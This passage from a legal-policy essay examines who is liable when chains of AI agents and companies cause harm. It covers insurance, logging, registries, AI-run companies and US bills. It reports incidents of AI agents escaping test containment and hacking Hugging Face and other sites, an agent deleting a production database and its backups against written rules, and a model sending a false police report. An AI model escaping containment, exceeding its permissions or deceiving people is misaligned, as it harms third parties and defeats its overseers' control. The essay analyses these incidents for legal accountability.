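Now a regulator requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 the product already achieves. The upstream company stops investing in safety, because it knows the downstream company must reach 0.4 to sell anything. It loses 0.05 in revenue but saves about 0.06 in costs. The downstream company makes the whole investment in safety, and its profit falls to 0.04. The rule has reduced safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

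For the version that considers only safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the downstream company has this effect whenever the two companies share the revenue. Standards for both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the upstream company and 1 in the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not reach this result without the standards, because once the upstream company had invested, the downstream company would earn more by cutting back its own investment.

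A lenient negligence standard that courts apply only to deployers might backfire in a similar way. But the model leaves out injuries and lawsuits, so it cannot show how much liability would improve safety. It also assumes that adapting a model never makes it less safe, though fine-tuning often does, and that buyers pay for safety, though they may not when the people at risk are strangers. Its results support putting duties on both companies more than they support Weil's focus on advanced AI developers. Anat Lior similarly argues in Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

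### Companies that cannot pay

Strict liability works less well on a company with few assets. Suppose the developer in the original example has only $250,000. It expects to lose $25,000 without the $20,000 fix and $10,000 with it. The fix would save it only $15,000, so it would not make the fix. Under negligence law, making the fix would free it from liability altogether and save it $25,000, which is more than the fix costs.

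Ramakrishnan makes the same point about catastrophes. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release at least improves its chances of persuading a jury that it was careful.

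Compulsory insurance, which Weil supports, would restore some of the incentive. An insurer covering the whole $1,000,000 would charge the small developer roughly $100,000 without the fix and $40,000 with it, so the developer would make the fix. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has made it. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough money to cover the risk could not release its system.

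By contrast, some ordinary business insurance is moving towards excluding injuries arising from generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording for this exclusion. A wealthy company without cover has more reason to be careful, because it must pay for injuries itself. But if D's policy contains the exclusion, the patient may recover only what D itself can pay.

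For larger disasters, Henson would copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires each American nuclear operator to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute up to a limit. Weil objects that the public bears any loss above the limit. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear plants, which engineers know how to make safe, but not for advanced AI, which nobody yet knows how to make safe at every level of capability.

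*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests that when an AI company causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other leading AI companies should cover the rest. They would then have a reason to monitor one another and share safety tools. Riskier companies would pay more, but Friedman's suggested measures of risk include computing power, model size and revenue. On these measures, a company that made its models safer without shrinking them would owe just as much, so the formula would also have to measure safety directly.

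Insurers and companies also need to know what the law is. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. That uncertainty makes insurance harder to price. It also makes it harder for the developer and the deployer to negotiate their contract, because neither knows how much the fix would save it.

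### Models that anyone can download

These incentives are weakest when a developer publishes its model's weights. The developer can then no longer monitor the model or correct every copy, and if it gives the model away, it cannot use the price to cover the cost of expected injuries. Strict liability might stop many such releases, including some that help independent researchers study AI safety. A negligence rule would let a court weigh a release's benefits against its danger.

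Publishing the weights can also protect a developer from lawsuits. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's computers, the developer's records may show it, but if the criminal runs a downloaded copy, the victim may never be able to prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release under both strict liability and negligence, but that under negligence the choice itself can count against them.

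Weil accepts that liability cannot cover every danger of open release. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by releasing an unsafe system too early. Meta could not plausibly be held liable for the resulting injuries, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of open models may be justified.

Contracts help less here too. If A had published its model, B could still pay A $20,000 to fix it, but B's competitors could then download the improved version for free, so each company would prefer to wait for another to pay.

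## Rules made for chains of agents: records, registries, presumptions and AI-run companies

Even under strict liability, a developer pays only for harm that its own system caused, so a victim who cannot identify the system responsible gets nothing. Some writers conclude that chains of agents need their own legal rules. Most of their proposals aim to trace every agent's act to a person or company that a court can hold liable. One would also create companies that are run by AI systems and lose money when those systems do harm.

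### Recording every handoff

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record each time one agent passes work to another. It would show which agent acted, which company developed that agent, what instructions the agent received and what it produced. In the dose-calculator case, the record would contain the orchestrator's message to E's model and the code the model returned.

She would also give every agent a standard identity that others can verify and trace to a developer. A log might record that agent 17 wrote the faulty code, but that doesn't help the patient if nobody can find out whose agent it was.

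Finally, she proposes a default rule for cases in which several companies' agents worked together and no person chose the combination. She suggests joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. In the dose-calculator case, that developer would probably be C, which built the agent, rather than A, which trained the underlying model.

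The choice of default matters most when records are missing, because a court cannot work out each company's share without evidence of what its agent did. A presumption could let the patient win against C unless C produced that evidence, which would give C a reason to keep its logs longer than thirty days. But legislators would have to specify what they are presuming, because if the rule presumes only that C owes the largest share, the patient still has to prove that somebody was careless or sold a defective product.

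Much of the technology already exists. The OpenTelemetry project publishes common formats for monitoring software, including one for tracing agents' actions and tool calls. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative that treats agent identity as a research priority. Srinivasan thinks the missing piece is a law that makes companies use such tools. Companies already log a good deal for debugging, but they have little reason to preserve a detailed record that a plaintiff could use against them.

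Messages between agents are also only part of the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can configure a shopping agent to favour certain retailers through settings that the user never sees. A handoff log would miss a similar setting in C's agent, such as a preference for the cheapest model, unless companies also had to record standing instructions and model versions. Companies would also have to keep the log long enough to cover delayed harm. In the earlier example, the infusion pump failed eight months after F copied D's function into it.

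Courts could achieve part of this without legislation by treating a failure to keep logs as careless, but they would do so only after an injury and one company at a time. A record of a chain is most useful if every company in it keeps compatible logs from the start.

### Finding the point where an agent left its task

Yao proposes that courts use such records to find the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The kind of interaction at that point would determine which existing doctrine applies.

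If a person controls each step and uses the AI as a tool, the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings apply. If the person and the agent plan the work together, Yao applies the rules on independent contractors, professional malpractice and careless misstatements. If the agent changes its own intermediate goals or acts without checking with the user, Yao calls this autonomous drift and compares it to an employee's personal errand, which is outside the scope of employment. Drift therefore weakens the case against the user and strengthens a product liability claim against the developer.

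In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised it to seek access to the event. Yao considers it crucial whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman and the agent shared or a route the agent chose without presenting it to him.

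The categories describe stages of an interaction, so a task can begin as joint planning and turn into drift. This task began as joint planning, because D set the goal of updating the dose calculator and left the method to the agent. Sending the work to E's model might be drift, particularly if D did not know that the agent could use outside models. Classifying it as drift would help D shift the loss to C, but it would help the patient less, because D released the calculator regardless of what the agent had done.

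Yao's method also focuses on exchanges between a person and an agent, but the mistake here may be in a message between agents. D's conversation with the orchestrator could look normal. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful in this case. It would require developers to build agents that verify the user's constraints, disclose what they do not know, confirm their understanding as they work and keep logs for investigators. An orchestrator that checked its constraints before delegating would be less likely to drop D's safety requirement.

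### The Operational Agency Graph

Records about an agent can also show what the people who built it wanted or should have foreseen. Mukherjee and Chang organise this evidence in what they call an Operational Agency Graph.

An AI system cannot be at fault in law, so under one proposal, three features of the system count as evidence of human fault. Its goals help to show its designers' purpose, its predictions and risk warnings help to show what they could foresee, and its safeguards help to show how much care they took. Courts already do something similar when they infer what a corporation knew from reports scattered among its employees.

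The graph has a point for each person, company and AI agent, and an arrow wherever one influenced another. Each arrow has a label, such as "design choice" or "instruction", and its legal importance is rated heavy, moderate or light. Mukherjee and Chang illustrate the graph with their example of an agent that copies copyrighted material for a market report. They call the main agent CreatorBot and its subagents ScraperBots, and invent evidence that a plaintiff might obtain.

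| Arrow | Invented evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to CreatorBot | The developer rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance. Internal tests and CreatorBot's own logs warned of infringement. The only safeguard was an easily evaded list of pirate sites, and CreatorBot could start subagents without telling the user. | Heavy |
| Ordinary user to CreatorBot | The user asked for a report on market trends. | Light |
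| Malicious user to CreatorBot | The user told CreatorBot to copy a competitor's private research and bypass any access restrictions. | Heavy |
| CreatorBot to ScraperBot | CreatorBot created the subagent because of the developer's design and the user's request. | No separate fault |

If the user is an ordinary one, the claim under the graph is against the developer, because the user could hardly have stopped subagents that the developer had hidden. If the user is malicious, two arrows in the graph are heavy. The user's instruction might be a superseding cause, but Mukherjee and Chang think the developer could still share liability for building a tool so easy to exploit.

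The last arrow matters most for chains of agents. Mukherjee and Chang treat CreatorBot's decision to create subagents as a predictable result of its design, so the decision does not end the developer's responsibility. This follows the Restatement's test for superseding causes.

Real cases will seldom be this easy, because their evidence will rarely be as damning as the evidence invented here. The graph does not calculate the weights, so two experts could draw the same arrows and rate them differently. Mukherjee and Chang also acknowledge that their framework does not address cause in fact, so it would not solve the 20% problem. The framework is more useful as a checklist of the documents the hospital patient's lawyer would request for each arrow, such as A's training goals, B's test results and C's rules for choosing outside models.

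As with safety tests, developers may record fewer warnings if plaintiffs can use them as evidence. A legal duty to keep logs would limit this.

### A registry of agents and the people behind them

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a registry that ties every AI system to one or more identified people or companies.

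Each registered system would operate under legal rules written so that software can check compliance while the agent works. For example, a rule might forbid C's agent from sending medical code to a model that C has not tested. Enforcing this rule could have prevented the patient's injury, whereas a log would only have helped to explain it. The design also includes a way to revoke an agent's authority.

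Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent broadly enough to include agents created by other agents, copies that agents make of themselves, and several agents acting together. A company therefore could not avoid the registry by letting its agent create the subagents. The definition still leaves open whether to register each subagent or the whole system. Claude Code has no cap on the number of subagents in a session, so registering each one could produce thousands of entries for agents that last a few minutes. Registering the whole system once would be easier, but the patient might then find only C or D in the registry and never learn that E's model wrote the code.

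A registry identifies possible defendants but does not determine which of them must pay. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the party responsible for an orchestrator should be strictly liable for the whole group of agents. They argue that such a rule would discourage companies from using agents unless the companies could manage and insure the risk.

Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. They also cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026, which suggests that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy made this way would have no registered owner, so the registry would work worst for some of the agents that most need tracing. As a partial answer, they propose that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems.

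### Companies that humans own and AI systems run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

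Investigators first need a way to link each act of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Srinivasan's logs and Blycha and colleagues' registry are meant to provide that link. Thick identity, a more ambitious idea, would divide AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise the unit that did wrong. An investigator would then know whether to treat the seventeen copies as one wrongdoer or seventeen.

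Arbel and colleagues want to penalise AI systems themselves because owners cannot supervise every decision their agents make. They compare such a system to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. It would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart and not the employee, who knew about the plan and could most easily have abandoned it. But a penalty works only if it falls on the right target. If courts always punish Anna for what her identical twin Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop.

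One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would disclose its owners. An AI manager would hold a secret cryptographic key, and an act would count as the company's only if it carried a digital certificate derived from that key.

The manager could give subagents limited permissions, called tokens. One subagent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, another to investigate services but not pay for them, and a third to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the token before dealing with the subagent. Investigators could trace an act from the token to the manager's key, and then to the owners. The A-corp could not blame a subagent for exceeding its role, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

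Tokens are better at preventing unauthorised acts than careless ones. In the dose-calculator case, a subagent with permission to write one function would pass every check and could still confuse milligrams with micrograms. The certificate would help the patient identify the responsible company, but it would not make the code safer.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp owns both. If the A-corp injures someone, a court takes some of its assets, which leaves the AI manager with less to pursue its goals. A capable manager would therefore take precautions even if it did not care about the law. It would also monitor its subagents and give broad authority only to those that shared its goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and close, so the survivors should come to behave like single agents. This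 process would not require anyone to inspect the models to find out their goals.

The evidence for this is thin. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. Responding to payoffs in a simulation is much easier than taking precautions against a lawsuit that may come years later or never.

The argument also assumes that the AI manager loses something when the company does, although the money belongs to human owners. Arbel and colleagues accept that owners might withdraw all the assets and close an A-corp whose AI had different goals from theirs. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, a damages award may hurt the owners more than the AI it is meant to deter.

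### When an A-corp cannot pay, or an agent has no A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, so owners would normally risk only what they had invested. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nothing.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent in which a master who gave an enslaved person a fund to manage was liable to creditors only up to the value of the fund, unless the master had ordered the transaction directly. But those creditors had chosen to do business with the person managing the fund, whereas a hospital patient has not chosen to deal with an AI agent.

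Limited liability can also remove the incentive on which the resource argument depends. Suppose D puts $50,000 into an A-corp that develops and sells the dose calculator. The calculator has a 3% chance of causing a $1,000,000 injury, and a $5,000 test would eliminate that risk. The test would prevent $30,000 of expected harm. But the A-corp can lose no more than $50,000, so the test reduces its own expected loss by only $1,500, and an AI manager that responds perfectly to its incentives will skip it.

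Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Arbel and colleagues expect courts to do this when an A-corp has too little capital, its owners mix its assets with their own, or it conceals fraud. They want courts to develop these rules aggressively. Existing rules may not be enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi alleged that the owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that these facts alone did not make the owner personally liable.

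An owner could similarly divide risky work among twenty A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this. A minimum insurance requirement would be more reliable. If the A-corp in the example had to carry $1,000,000 of cover, the patient could collect in full and the insurer would have a reason to insist on the test. Arbel and colleagues are open to more liability for owners, including unlimited liability, if experience shows it is needed.

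Arbel and colleagues also accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Suppliers can refuse to deal with an agent that has no A-corp, but that does not protect a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that such an agent drives. Some agents would present false credentials, and some customers would prefer not to ask for any. The proposal would eventually require any AI agent that takes significant public actions to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to check its credentials. A business that failed to check might share the liability. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

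Some agents would still operate outside the system. Arbel and colleagues expect these agents to have trouble buying computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could sue. This is plausible for a large operation, but a small open-source model may need only its user's computer. Agents in countries that do not require A-corps would also be outside the system, at least until governments agreed to recognise one another's registries.

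The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, on the grounds that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would expose the humans behind an AI system. That depends on the registry being accurate, and a criminal could pay someone else to pose as the owner.

### What Congress and the White House propose

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Stanciuc (*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be liable for what they build. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents quickly and repair any harm. Neither statement settles who the creator is when an agent built by one company gives work to another company's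 model. On December 2, Rossini (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026) still saw essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it has not got past committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. A developer would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

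The bill deals with chains of companies more than with chains of agents. It would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and that alters, for example, the product's purpose, function or design. B's medical fine-tuning would probably not qualify if A sold its model for that kind of use. If an orchestrator retrained a model overnight without telling anyone, a court would have to decide whether a deployer had deliberately changed it.

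According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer was available and solvent. This rule is almost the reverse of making the deployer pay for harm caused by every agent its agent creates. It is also hard to apply to a chain, because A, B, C and E might all count as developers and only some might be solvent.

The bill's rule on contracts could matter more in the dose-calculator case. The rule would make a contract term between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if it unreasonably limited liability for harm caused by an AI system. If C's contract with D excluded liability for generated code, D might still be able to recover from C.

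The AI AGENT Act comes closest to regulating delegation between agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026, on the day OpenAI reported that its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he cited the incident in support of the bill. But the stated purpose of the June discussion draft is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026).

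Senator Warner's bill would give consumers' agents access to certain large online platforms. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. These agents would have to show other websites that they had valid authorisation. The June draft would also have barred an agent's provider from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The bill introduced in July requires documented, limited and revocable authorisation and records of what the agent does, according to The Regulatory Review.

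A consent rule like the one in the draft probably would not apply to C's agent, since the bill concerns consumer-facing agents and D is a business. If it did apply, C's agent would have had to ask before using E's model. The bill's registry is also unlikely to have covered the agents that OpenAI was testing when they attacked Hugging Face. The consent and records provisions could supply useful evidence, but they do not determine how several companies would share the cost of an injury.

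Senators Hawley and Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities. In a chain of agents, liability would depend largely on who counts as the operator of a subagent that another company's agent started. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

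Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If it covered harm from faulty code as well as harm the model causes directly, it would help the hospital patient more than the Hawley-Murphy bill, which concerns hacking.

In September, Senate negotiators were reportedly discussing requiring AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). A single wrong dose is not a catastrophe in this sense. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, it could therefore remove California's AB 316 without giving the patient anything in its place.

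### The dose-calculator case with better records

Suppose the law had required C to keep a log of every handoff. The patient's best claim would depend on what it showed.

| What the log shows | Effect on the patient's claims |
|---|---|
| D mentioned patients' safety, but the orchestrator left it out of its instructions | The claim against C is stronger, as is the claim against A or B if its training caused the omission. E has a better defence. |
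| The orchestrator passed on the safety requirement, but E's model still confused the units | The claim against E is stronger. C must still explain why its agent accepted the code. |
| D never mentioned patients' safety | The claim against D is stronger. A, B and E can all argue that they had no warning, and C can argue that its agent had nothing to pass on. |

The log would not show whether an omission began with A's training or B's, so the patient would still need an expert to test the two models side by side.

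Logs could, however, change the result of the 20% problem. In that example, A skipped $500,000 of testing that would have prevented two of ten injuries, but no patient could prove that theirs was one of the two. Suppose the tests would have caught only omissions that occur when the orchestrator delegates to another company's model. If the logs show that such omissions injured two of the ten patients, those two can prove that A's carelessness harmed them, and A owes them $2 million. Testing would then save A a net $1.5 million, as it would under strict liability. The other eight patients would still have no negligence claim against A.

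Suppose C's agent worked through an A-corp that C owned, and E's model wrote the code under one of its tokens. The patient could sue the A-corp for the agents' faulty work without proving which one made the mistake, and the A-corp could not call E an independent contractor. If D had only $300,000, an A-corp with $1,000,000 of insurance could cover the remaining $700,000. If the A-corp had $50,000 and no insurance, the patient would collect $350,000 in total, unless a court made C pay as the owner or the patient proved a separate claim against A, B, C or E.

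## What developers could have foreseen: incidents, lawsuits and experiments

Logs can show what went wrong in a chain of agents, but A was careless only if it should have expected that kind of failure. Supporters of developer liability think a careful developer can anticipate much of the harm that subagents and descendant models do. People who would hold only the deployer liable think that usually only D can anticipate it. Courts ask what a company knew, or should have known, when it acted. A study published in November cannot show that a company was careless in June, so the dates of incidents and experiments matter.

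### A nonprofit's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

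LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking statute, which makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer system without permission, or to cause such access. The statute lets the owner of the hacked computers or data sue, but LASST owns neither, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a private party challenge unlawful business practices if it lost money or property because of them. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, so LASST has a reasonable chance of staying in court. Time spent preparing the lawsuit would not count.

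Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly will be harder. Some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their recorded reasoning, according to a report by the research nonprofit METR that LASST cites. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and a court may not treat what it recorded as something OpenAI knew. LASST instead alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

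To support this, LASST points to decisions people made. It alleges that OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the filters that normally stop dangerous cyber activity, and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, three days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

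If these allegations are true, a careful company would have expected more trouble, but they are weaker evidence of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. LASST also cites AB 316, which stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, but losing that defence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents would do. Hugging Face would not have to prove knowledge in a negligence suit, though the economic loss rule might block a claim for purely financial costs.

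LASST is not seeking damages but an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access through agents that it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Because the wording includes agents that OpenAI only develops, the order might cover an agent that a customer runs, if OpenAI knew what the agent was doing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### California's suit

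On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the public. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The state does not have to show that it lost money.

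Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task, but removed their safeguards during tests. He also alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that in the weeks before July it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

These allegations fit the Restatement's test for scope of liability well. The main reason to contain and monitor an agent that can hack is that it may otherwise attack a stranger. If OpenAI contained or monitored its agents badly, the risk of an attack like the one on Hugging Face is what made its conduct careless. Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI could have predicted which company the agents would attack.

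According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also lists intrusions at the RubyGems software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and other sites. The RubyGems attack happened in May, but Constantin reports that it came to light only after July. If OpenAI had not noticed that attack, it could not have served as a warning. California can argue that better monitoring would have caught it, but would then have to prove that OpenAI's monitoring was careless. Similarly, the number of times OpenAI lost control matters less than how many of those incidents it knew about before the Hugging Face attack.

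Knowledge of a danger also matters in nuisance law. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a judgment against former lead paint makers because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI is more directly connected to the harm than they were, because it ran the tests itself.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It also wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations that lost money, and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every user who read a misleading statement. Penalties go to the government, so they would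 not compensate Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claim that every major lab has identified the challenge may hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a careful lab should expect such a problem. The same claim could help on breach if OpenAI can show that no lab had a better way to contain its agents. Even then, a court could decide that the whole industry was careless, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows.

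Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

### Why these suits do not test a chain of companies

OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, which makes it, in LASST's words, "both the developer and deployer". So no court will have to choose among a developer, a modifier and a deployer, or decide who is liable for a subagent that runs on another company's model. Even if California won completely, that would establish little about what A owes a patient injured by D's software.

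Since OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, other labs that test hacking agents can hardly claim they did not know that large groups of agents might attack an outsider. Companies that build ordinary coding products learned less from it, because the attack involved experimental models that allegedly lacked their usual safeguards. The hospital patient could not use the attack to show that a wrong dose was foreseeable, because it provides little evidence about mistakes in arithmetic.

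A third suit, from November, relies on knowledge that is much more general. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits allege that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX know that their models do not consistently act as intended, and that there is no reliable way to control them. Whitmer is one of the lawyers. Much of the early part of the complaint quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe and human extinction.

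A chief executive's fear that AI may end the world does not help a court decide whether the company should have tested how its model delegates medical work. Like the broad description of the dose-calculator case, it would make almost any injury foreseeable to almost anyone. The specific incidents in the complaint are more useful. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A developer that knows about this incident can expect an agent to send false information to strangers, and can restrict the forms and messages the agent may submit.

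### Four companies and a deleted database

The deletion of PocketOS's live database, described earlier, did involve a chain of companies. The coding agent was Cursor's product and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his own account within about two days in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

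Crane had created the access token to manage web addresses. He says he did not know that Railway's tokens worked for every operation, including deleting stored data. Railway required no confirmation for the deletion and kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the agent's command destroyed both. PocketOS's newest separate copy was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at car rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS later got its data back.

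The table shows what each company might have noticed before the deletion on April 24, 2026, mainly according to Crane.

| Company | Role | Earlier warning sign | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Reports of coding agents deleting users' data, if its models were involved | Train the model to ask before using a credential it has found |
| Cursor | Seller of the agent | In December 2025 one of its staff acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files despite an order to stop | Block destructive commands in software instead of relying on written rules |
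| Railway | Outside service provider | Customers had asked for years for tokens with limited powers | Restrict tokens and delay deletions |
| PocketOS | Deployer | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups | Keep a separate backup, and keep tokens where the agent cannot read them |

Crane had an interest in blaming the other companies, and he had already contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab points out on Railway's blog that the request was properly authenticated and that Railway's system treated it like any other command. This account is fair, but it helps Railway less now that companies routinely give agents access to such systems. Crane says Railway was promoting a service for AI agents the day before the deletion.

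The best evidence against Railway is the deletion delay in its own dashboard. A person who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to change their mind, whereas a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the programming interface. American courts generally do not admit later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But the dashboard's delay existed before the incident, so a plaintiff could use it to show that Railway knew of a cheap precaution and had applied it only to dashboard deletions.

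Crane gives a lot of weight to the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards even if it is wrong. The log of the command, the token and the written rules is much more reliable.

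After the April incident, sellers and deployers of coding agents should expect that an agent may break a written rule and use any credential it can reach. A deployer that protects its live systems only by telling the agent to be careful would now struggle to show reasonable care. But the incident does not establish who should compensate an injured person. Most of the losses were financial, so the economic loss rule would be a serious obstacle for the rental firms, whose contracts were with PocketOS. The EU directive would not help them either, because it does not cover business data.

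Crane also describes only one agent at PocketOS, though several companies supplied parts of the system that failed. The Hugging Face attack involved many agents, but one company ran them all. The dose-calculator case combines a chain of agents with a chain of companies, and neither incident is a test of that combination.

### Experiments on groups of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure by having human experts read the records of runs from several popular multi-agent systems. Some came from how people had designed the system, some from agents working at cross purposes, and some from poor checking of the finished work.

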